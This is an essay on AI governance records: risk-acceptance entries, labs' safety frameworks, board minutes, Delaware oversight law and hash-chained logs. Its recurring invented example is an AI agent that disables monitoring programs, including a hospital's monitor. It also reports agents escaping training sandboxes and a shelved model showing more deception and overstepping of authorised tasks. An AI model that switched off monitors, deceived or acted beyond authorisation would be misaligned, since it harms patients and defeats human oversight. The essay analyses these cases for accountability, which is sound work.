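The published report stated that the model rarely took actions its user had not authorised. This was true, as the rate was 0.3%, but the company still expected up to three disabled monitors a week. The investigator can also see that the risk acceptance lapsed on 14 May, when the update introduced a new version of the standing instructions. The agent had therefore been running for weeks without a valid acceptance when it switched off the hospital's monitor in June. She can now ask who was supposed to notice the lapse, and whether an account manager ever had the conversation with the hospital.

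This entry would be uncomfortable for Hallam to read in court. Real entries would probably be vaguer, especially in the rows on dissent and remaining risk. A company that wants useful records therefore needs a reviewer who sends vague entries back.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They "will make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the report and criticism go to the two decision-makers. After approving the report, they send it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback, to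 the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

The feedback that accompanies the report is the closest thing in the policy to a record of dissent. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic began using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, the next report reviews how the company made that decision and whether it still appears reasonable. The policy doesn't require a record of rejected options, an expiry date or the findings that would reverse a decision. Reports follow a regular schedule, so an ordinary release may not have its own, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

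These written reasons matter more than they would have under the policy's first version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following the industry recommendations alone. Outsiders could check the old rule by comparing a capability level with the safeguards in place, but they can check a judgement that benefits outweigh risks only by examining the reasons for it.

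*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, leaves the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or a delegate, and allows the board to reverse it. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

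OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the safeguards down, before it had installed any. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level, and later released it. A reviewer would want the dates on which OpenAI specified, installed and tested the safeguards, and the name of the person who judged them sufficient.

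Accounts also conflict over who gives the advice. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, the company was reported to be revising the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A decision record should therefore name the individual advisers and the version of the rules they applied.

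Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework introduces three councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so a reader can't tell which council has to approve a given plan, or what happens if two disagree. The company may settle both points internally, but a record for each plan would have to state them.

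### Matching the signature to the risk

The US military has a more exact rule for who may accept a risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard's severity, from negligible to catastrophic (for instance, a death or at least $10 million in losses), and its probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines these ratings into a risk level. Defence acquisition rules let programme managers accept low and medium risks, programme executive officers accept serious risks, and each service's acquisition executive accept high risks. The official accepting the risk must sign before the system exposes people to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree.

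Parts of this carry over easily to AI. A developer can decide in advance who may accept which risks, and bar a product manager from accepting the risk of a possible mass-casualty event. Anthropic's policy requires extra approval based on the kind of argument made rather than the size of the risk. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar dangers anyway.

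The matrix itself transfers poorly to AI. The risk that an agent disables a hospital's monitor and a patient dies has catastrophic severity. If engineers call its probability occasional, the risk is high and needs the most senior signature. But if they call it improbable, which the standard defines as below one in a million over the life of the system, the risk is medium and the programme manager can sign. A team with a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

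Testing can't settle whether a risk is as low as one in a million. If a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Even if each trial represented the whole life of one deployment, a team would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of one in a million. The example had 2,000 trials and six failures. No comparable trials exist for a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon, because the attacker chooses the method and adapts to the defences.

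MIL-STD-882E makes an exception for software because past data seldom give the probability that a software function will fail. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over the hazard, from none to fully autonomous. That rating and the severity of the possible harm determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. If a team leaves out the work required at the top level, it has to document the software's contribution to risk as high. An AI developer could rank signatures the same way, by the worst plausible harm and by how much the model can do before a person can stop it. The hospital agent would rank at the top on both measures, however unlikely people thought the harm was.

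Two parts of the military process for accepting risk still don't transfer to AI companies. A military user representative can speak for the crews who will operate the system, but no customer of an AI company can speak for everyone a pandemic would affect. Seniority is also a poor substitute for independence at a company whose chief executive has more at stake in the launch than anyone else.

### Decisions to continue training

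Until recently, published decision procedures dealt mostly with release. OpenAI's agents broke out during training and testing, which made the decision to continue a run as important as the decision to release a model.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its research environments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs could validate the safeguards and produce "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident involving Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level.

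This is a better public decision record than most. It includes the decision, the reasons for it and the kind of evidence that would reverse it. A full record would also include how much evidence was enough, who would judge it and what resources each option would take. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is large enough for colleagues to argue about.

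On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case applies only in a given context. For a training run, that context is the company's own network, so a newly found sandbox vulnerability can invalidate the safety case even if the model hasn't changed.

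*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the procedure. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. In a dissent report, someone from another team points out any flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

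Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run that leaders have already approved pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If a new problem undermines the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run. The senior leader of a run is accountable for its safety case, and performance reviews take safety into account. Internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to change them.

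These steps cover more of a full decision record than any of the three companies' frameworks do. The dissent report is the most useful addition, since it guarantees that somebody writes the case against going ahead. It shouldn't replace objections that staff volunteer, because an assigned critic may not know what worries the engineer who watches the run every night. The record should also cover the veto, even when nobody uses it. If three leaders each approve without comment, a reviewer can't tell whether all three read the dissent report or each relied on the other two.

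On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

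The public therefore learned the outcome and the general reason mainly from journalists. A decision record would also include the pass mark, the scores, the names of those who wanted to release anyway, and the result that would have changed the decision. Those details became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A reviewer with the September record could check whether the newer model had passed the tests that the older one failed, using the same pass mark.

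### Value judgements that look technical

Some decisions never reach a decision-maker because nobody involved thinks of them as decisions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that AI safety depends on dozens of judgements about what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies present these judgements as matters of method. Two of her examples come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

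Martino Lena writes that, in section 10.1.1, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it tests what the model can do. A model that declines a dangerous task might be unable or unwilling to do it, and OpenAI assumes it is unwilling. She considers this choice defensible and partly disclosed, but objects that the card doesn't distinguish it from a technical one, although it reflects a view about whether overrating a dangerous ability is worse than missing it.

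The rule can matter a lot, as the example evaluation from February shows. With all safeguards on, the model answered correctly in 96 of 1,200 attempts and refused in 1,031.

| How the testers treat refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 96 / 1,200 | 8.0% |
| Left out | 96 / 169 | 56.8% |
| As successes | 1,127 / 1,200 | 93.9% |

A reader who saw only one of these scores could be badly misled about the model's ability. But the choice between them is less purely a matter of values than Martino Lena suggests, because testers can also measure the ability with the refusal training removed. In the example, that measurement gave 44%, so counting refusals as successes would have more than doubled the apparent ability. Removing refusals can damage a model, so deciding which number to trust still takes some judgement.

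Her second example comes from section 9 of the card, which reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning, the text the model writes while it works through a problem, had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway. It treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and stated that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring. Support for the reported decline also comes from inside the company. In a letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that Korbak had worked on finding the cause in Astra-class models.

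This one amounts to a risk acceptance, though it isn't called one, because it states a risk, a decision to proceed and a condition for the future. To make the condition checkable, the record would need to include a measure of how readable the reasoning was at release and how large a drop would block the next model. Martino Lena's point is stronger here, because no experiment can determine how much lost oversight is too much.

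In her third example, Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell whether either choice came from good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure.

She proposes a public list classifying the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, would be responsible for the list. It could follow the stages of the EU's Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would match each decision to a point on the list and state the principles behind it, but could still decide as they liked. The Office could then see which companies make similar choices and which one regularly differs, and ask why.

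### Whether the record becomes a ritual

A fixed list may turn into a form that staff fill in without thinking. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thought the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Because he was responsible for so many safety documents, his conclusion is a fair reason to doubt that another document will help.

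How far the objection holds depends on what staff must enter on the form. If the entry for refusals requires only whether the company made a value judgement and why, staff could paste "Yes, to be cautious" into each new form, and it would be true for every model. They would have to enter 8%, 57% and 94% if the form instead required the score under each rule the company rejected. Those numbers would change with every model, and a regulator could recompute them from the transcripts. An entry on monitoring could likewise require the measured drop that would stop the next release.

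A fixed list can also miss new kinds of decision. Martino Lena notes that the Office could start at once, because all three of her examples come from public documents. But a list built this way begins with choices that companies have already revealed. If the Office had drawn one up in early 2026, the list might well have had no category for the judgement that mattered most at OpenAI that May, which was how seriously to take unexplained traffic from a test environment. The Office would have to add categories after incidents and let companies' staff propose them, which would make comparisons over time somewhat harder.

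Reviewers can look for signs that a record has become a formality, such as the same sentences recurring from one release to the next, an approval given ten minutes after a 200-page report, or no waiver ever having been refused. The August pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that OpenAI's process can change decisions, but they don't show that written records contributed.

The dissent field is the hardest to interpret because a reviewer can't tell whether a blank means agreement or fear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, and warned its safety overseers that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that OpenAI has defended the dismissals, alleging a breach of trust. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will leave the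 field blank.

Anonymity might help people record objections. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, offers at least one recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises to document each report and what it finds. But that channel is only for breaches, so an engineer who thinks a permitted release is unwise can't use it and would have to sign the objection.

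## Recording what the board was told and what it decided

A signed objection usually goes to an executive, but final authority in a company belongs to the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. Most directors are part-time and meet only a few times a year. Nearly everything they know about a model comes from summaries written by the executives they supervise.

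The risk acceptance for the March release shows what Ruth Hallam, the chief product officer, knew when she approved it, but not what the directors above her knew. If their summary left out the tests in which the agent switched off monitoring programs, they were supervising the release unaware of its main known risk.

The hospital investigator would normally turn to the board's minutes, but would probably find little detail there. Company lawyers know that an opponent may read the minutes in court, so they tend to write just enough to prove that a discussion took place.

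### What a safety minute would contain

Suppose the board's safety committee met on 27 February, four days before the release. The table compares ordinary minutes of that meeting with minutes that would help the investigator.

| Item | Ordinary minute | Safety minute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers received | "The committee received an update on m4.1.0." | Release summary, version 3, four pages, sent the evening before. Test report 61 listed as a source but not supplied |
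| Questions asked | "A discussion followed." | A director asked whether the agent had ever switched off a safeguard. Ruth Hallam answered: "Rarely, and only in simulation." |
| Warnings | No entry | Hallam mentioned that one team wanted three more weeks. Nobody from that team attended |
| Decision | "The committee noted the update." | No objection to release on 3 March. The committee will see the first month's count of disabled programs on 10 April |
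| Dissent | No entry | One director wanted to read test report 61 first. The chair replied that the delivery date left no time |

The investigator can compare Hallam's answer with the risk acceptance Hallam signed three days later, which included a forecast of about three disabled programs a week. She can ask whether Hallam already had that forecast on 27 February, and whether anyone gave the committee its count in April. She couldn't even tell from the ordinary minute that a director had raised the subject.

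The list of papers is probably the most valuable row and the easiest to fill in, since the secretary only has to write down each paper's title, version number and time of sending. The other rows need judgement, and the secretary often works for the company's chief lawyer. Directors also usually correct a draft before they approve it, and a warning could disappear in the process, so the company should keep both the draft and the approved version.

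### What published frameworks give the board

Well-kept minutes can still record bad information, so directors need a source inside the company that doesn't depend on management. Internal audit is meant to provide one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that internal auditors report directly to the board, which approves their work plan. They can check whether release rules, escalation routes and override powers work as described. These governance audits cost less than model audits and stay valid for longer, because decision procedures change more slowly than models.

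Few safety frameworks provide for this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows the scores for the two criteria most directly related to the board.

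| Company | Oversight by a board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% or less | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, NVIDIA | 10% or less | 0% |

No company scored well on both board oversight and internal audit. OpenAI's framework lets directors reverse a release decision but provides no internal auditor to check the reports they receive from executives. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit because its framework falls under the company's general audit arrangements, though Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure.

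Outside review fills part of the gap. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% on the outside review criterion for promising a yearly external audit of compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75%, but its roughly annual review covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also made Anthropic the only company with a clear oversight body beyond its board.

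These scores measure companies' public promises, not their conduct. A company may have capable auditors its framework never mentions, or ignore a committee its framework describes at length. Frameworks have also changed since they were scored. Even so, the low scores don't reflect technical difficulty. A company that adopted the best governance provision found among the twelve would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%.

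Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have a further reason to act. Under the code, they should assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety approvals

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. Part of the disagreement concerned the deployment safety board, an internal panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models before release. The panel was separate from the board of directors, which relied on executives to report what the panel had approved.

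Keach Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, describes two episodes from the winter of 2022. In one, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it at the meeting.

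Some of this later came up under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a charity to a profit-making company. Toner testified that Altman lacked candour and resisted oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board could not trust what it heard, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A former employee, Rosie Campbell, told the court about the use of GPT-4 in India before the panel's review.

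A third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether that was true. Murati had checked the statement with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, according to TechYes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* quotes her wider complaint, also made in testimony, that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

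OpenAI's account is different. After Altman's return, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Tech Brew reports that during the trial, Altman's lawyers filed a brief complaining that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had presented unsubstantiated accusations to the jury. Musk owns a competitor, and Murati herself called her criticism "completely management related".

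The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is also weaker than the number of people who repeated the story suggests. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had compiled a 52-page document for the independent directors. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". But in a deposition in October 2025 he said that the Turbo allegation had come from Murati, that he hadn't spoken to Kwon about it, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel. At the trial, Molo suggested to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, that Altman had released Turbo without a review and falsely told others it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was giving an opinion on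 assumed facts.

KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Those claims concerned the company's change of purpose, so the verdict did not resolve what Altman told his colleagues about safety reviews.

A few ordinary documents could have settled most of these questions quickly. For the three enhancements, the directors needed the panel's dated list of approvals in their board papers and a minute of what Altman told them. For India, they needed the date of the panel's approval, if there was one, and the date Microsoft first gave users access. For Turbo, they needed a written opinion from the legal department that named the model, and the panel's own record of whether it had reviewed the model. These documents would at least distinguish a false statement from a disputed memory, but they couldn't show whether Altman meant to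 mislead anyone, since he may have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer.

Sutskever's document was a poor substitute for an agreed, dated account. He sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak, and most of its screenshots came from one colleague. When staff demanded reasons for Altman's dismissal, the directors had no agreed account to show them. Having one might not have changed the outcome, since many employees had other reasons to want Altman back, but it would have made the decision easier to explain.

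OpenAI has since given its directors a larger formal role. In 2024, after a 90-day review, it adopted recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee, including independent governance for safety and security. The committee has power over releases but depends on executives for information, the same weakness Toner encountered when she asked for proof in 2022.

### When silent minutes count against directors

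Short minutes can also leave directors without evidence that they did their job. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, has the best-known law on this.

Shareholders there can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, but they rarely win. They have to show bad faith, for instance that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. Directors who tried to oversee the company but failed are usually not held liable.

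*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder obtained the company's board records and found no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports before the deaths, but the minutes contained no evidence that they had told the directors, who had received some favourable information instead. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision, partly because the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, the most important risk for an ice-cream maker.

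Blue Bell argued that it complied with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this didn't amount to a system for the board itself to monitor safety. A court could reach the same conclusion about an AI developer whose directors heard about revenue, computing power and launch dates at every meeting but about dangerous capabilities only when an executive chose to raise them.

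The Boeing case followed in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents before they sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, that directors had no regular time to discuss it, and that managers had no routine for passing on safety complaints. After the crashes, David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive, told journalists that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The shareholders used the board's records to argue that this was untrue, and the judge let the main claim against the directors proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million.

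Neither court found the directors liable. Both ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support a claim. The minutes matter at that stage because, if a company has handed over its board records and they contain no discussion of safety, the judge may infer that the board probably didn't discuss it.

Under the rulings, evidence that a process exists helps directors even if it doesn't show that the process works. A developer's directors might satisfy the rulings with a safety committee, a quarterly agenda item and a line saying they discussed the item for forty minutes. The ordinary minute from 27 February would help them in this kind of lawsuit, even though it is useless to the hospital investigator.

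In March 2025 Delaware narrowed what shareholders can inspect before they sue. They can still get the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received in connection with an action the board took, and certain other formal documents. For anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular document is essential. If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce records that serve the same function, which could include e-mails.

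Formal minutes therefore matter more than they did in the Boeing case, since a shareholder may have little else to base a complaint on. Directors who oversaw safety carefully have a stronger reason to record it in the minutes, because a judge may never see the e-mails that would otherwise have proved it. Directors whose oversight was lax have a reason to keep minutes that are formally complete but short on detail, since a company with no minutes at all risks having to hand over e-mails.

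The wording about board papers may also create a gap. Many safety briefings end with the directors noting them rather than voting, and such a briefing is arguably not connected with any action. In the invented case, the release summary of 27 February might fall outside the list for that reason. A committee could avoid the problem by recording a definite decision each time, even if it decides to let the release go ahead.

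### Whether a record makes people guarded

The main objection to fuller minutes is that people speak less freely when they know someone is writing down what they say. An engineer may soften a warning, a director may not ask a question that makes her look ignorant, and the real discussion may move to a phone call. If so, fuller minutes could lead to worse decisions. The US central bank provides unusually good evidence on this, because its staff recorded the same committee word for word before and after its members knew that outsiders would read the transcripts.

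The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Until 1976 it kept detailed accounts of its discussions and released them after five years, but it stopped when members feared that they might have to publish sooner. Staff continued to tape the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members assumed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that transcripts going back to 1976 still existed, and under pressure the committee agreed to publish them, lightly edited, with a five-year delay.

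Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used the transcripts from Greenspan's years as chairman to test two predictions. People who expect an audience might prepare better, which the three economists call discipline. They might also avoid saying anything unusual, which is conformity. Both effects should be stronger in newer members, whose reputations are less settled, so the economists compared how newer and longer-serving members changed:

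effect = (newer members after 1993 − newer members before) − (experienced members after − experienced members before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everyone's speech equally, such as a change in the economy. The economists measured speech with a program that groups words into topics by which words tend to occur together, then estimates how much of each member's speech belongs to each topic.

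They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered a wider range of topics and used more figures after 1993 than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the later discussion of interest rate policy, newer members took less part in the back-and-forth, kept to a narrower range of topics and sounded more like Greenspan. The economists also measured each member's influence by checking whether others later took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of independence.

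Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) found, less encouragingly, that members voiced less disagreement once they knew the transcripts would become public. Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts to identify each member's stated view on interest rates, then compared how often members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposals before and after the change. This finding relies more on a simple comparison over time, so other explanations, such as Greenspan's growing authority during the 1990s, are harder to rule out. It also matters more for safety, because one correct objection can be worth more than many well-prepared briefings.

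Neither study measured whether interest-rate decisions became better or worse. The pressure to conform may well be greater at an AI developer, where staff can lose their jobs and directors can face lawsuits, than on the committee, whose members feared embarrassment. On the other hand, the committee faced word-for-word publication with names attached, which hardly anyone proposes for a company's board. Neither study tested a short private minute that only a regulator can read.

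The five-year delay did not remove the effect, presumably because five years is short compared with a career. A longer delay might help people speak freely, but it would not help the hospital investigator, who needs the February minute in August. It makes more sense to give readers different levels of access than to delay the minute for everyone. A regulator could see it immediately, while the public gets a summary soon afterwards and the names much later, if at all.

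The committee's current practice is a reasonable model for the contents. Three weeks after each meeting, it publishes a summary that describes the range of views without naming who held them, and it names anyone who voted against the decision. A safety committee could likewise leave out the name of someone who asked a hesitant question, as long as it records the question and the answer. It should still name the executive who answered, because the directors relied on that answer.

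Minutes that record only votes would miss most of the disagreement. In an earlier study of the transcripts, *The FOMC* (2005), Meade found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate in discussion about 30% of the time, while official dissents ran at about 7.5%, so roughly three in four disagreements never reached the vote. Some of those members had probably changed their minds, and others may have decided that a formal dissent wasn't worth the trouble over a quarter of a percentage point, but in a record of votes both groups are counted as agreeing.

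A board could avoid this by asking everyone for a position instead of waiting for someone to object. Before the meeting, and before hearing the chief executive's view, each director and senior safety adviser would write two or three sentences on whether they support the release and what worries them most. They would then have less to conform to, and nobody would stand out for filing an opinion because everyone would have to. The secretary would keep the originals with the minute, and anyone who changed their mind during the discussion could add the reason.

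This would have taken the developer in the invented case perhaps an hour. The head of agent safety, who wanted three more weeks, would have had to give the directors her reasons in writing. On 27 February, the directors had only Hallam's statement that one team wanted more time.

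## How alteration of a record can be detected

The minute of 27 February and the risk acceptance of 2 March are ordinary files on the developer's computers, and anyone with the right access could have softened the wording of either one before the investigator wrote in August. The file's date wouldn't reveal the change, because an administrator can set it to any value. Cryptographic methods that are decades old and need little computing power can expose such a change.

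### Hashes and chains

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from a single letter to a whole checkpoint, into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a small change gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a different input with a given SHA-256 hash, so someone who alters an entry can't keep its old hash.

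A hash chain protects a whole record by feeding each entry's hash into the next one:

hash of entry *i* = SHA-256(entry *i* ‖ hash of entry *i* − 1)

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Ojewale and colleagues use this design in their Python library, which stores entries in a text file, one per line. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash and its own. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. Three entries from the March release might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

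| Entry | Content | prev_hash | curr_hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test report 61: the agent switched off the monitor in 6 of 2,000 tasks | GENESIS | 4b1f |
| 2 | Ruth Hallam accepts the remaining risk | 4b1f | c92a |
| 3 | Release of m4.1.0 | c92a | 07de |

In August someone changes the 6 in the first entry to 0. The library's verify_log function starts at the top of the file and recomputes every hash. For the first entry it gets e35c, but the file has 4b1f. The function returns "false", the number of entries it checked, and the position of the first mismatch. If that person also replaces 4b1f with e35c, the mismatch moves to the second entry, which still contains the old hash of the first.

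The verifier has to write out each entry in exactly the form the original software used, because one extra space changes the hash. Upgrading the logging software can change that form and cause false alarms, so a company should keep the old version for checking old entries.

### What the owner of the file can still do

Someone who controls the whole file can alter an entry, recompute the hashes, and end up with a chain that passes the check. For a million short entries, this would take an ordinary laptop a few seconds. An investigator can therefore use a hash chain alone to detect a damaged disk or a clumsy edit, but not careful tampering by the company that owns the file.

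Deleting the newest entries is even easier because it requires no new hashes. If the last lines in the file are June's weekly counts of disabled programs, the company can remove them and the rest still forms a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong for a chain alone, though they also suggest strengthening the file with an external timestamping or transparency service.

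Someone outside the company can detect both attacks by keeping a copy of the newest hash. Suppose the regulator had received 07de on the evening of 3 March. The rewritten chain ends in a different hash, and the chain without its third entry doesn't contain 07de. The company can't fix either version, because it would need different data that produces the same hash.

### Anchoring and timestamps

Giving a log's newest hash to an outsider is called anchoring. It requires very little data, because a 32-byte hash covers every entry up to that point, however many there are. A developer that anchored its log every hour would send 8,760 hashes a year, or about 280 kilobytes. The recipient can't read the entries from the hash, so the developer reveals no trade secrets.

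The interval between anchors matters because the company can rewrite anything it has logged since the last one without being detected. Hallam accepted the risk at 16:40 on 2 March. With an anchor every midnight, she or a colleague would have had more than seven hours to change the entry unnoticed. The test team recorded its plan for the biology evaluation at 09:10 on 2 February. If the first test started at 11:00, an anchor at 10:00 would prove that the plan came before that test. With only a nightly anchor, there would be just the company's word that the plan came first.

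Anchors set the earliest and latest times at which an entry could have been added to the chain. If the 2 March anchor covers an entry but the 1 March anchor doesn't, the entry must have been added in the 24 hours between them. The time written in the entry itself doesn't prove when it was added, because the company can set it to anything.

The recipient could be a regulator, an auditor or a customer. Ojewale and colleagues describe a version for companies that depend on each other's records but don't want to share them. One company gives another a signed reference to an entry, with hashes of the relevant files and a few details that aren't sensitive, such as the model version. If the developer had sent the hospital group such a reference with the May update, the investigator could have obtained the version number from the group and checked the developer's answer against it.

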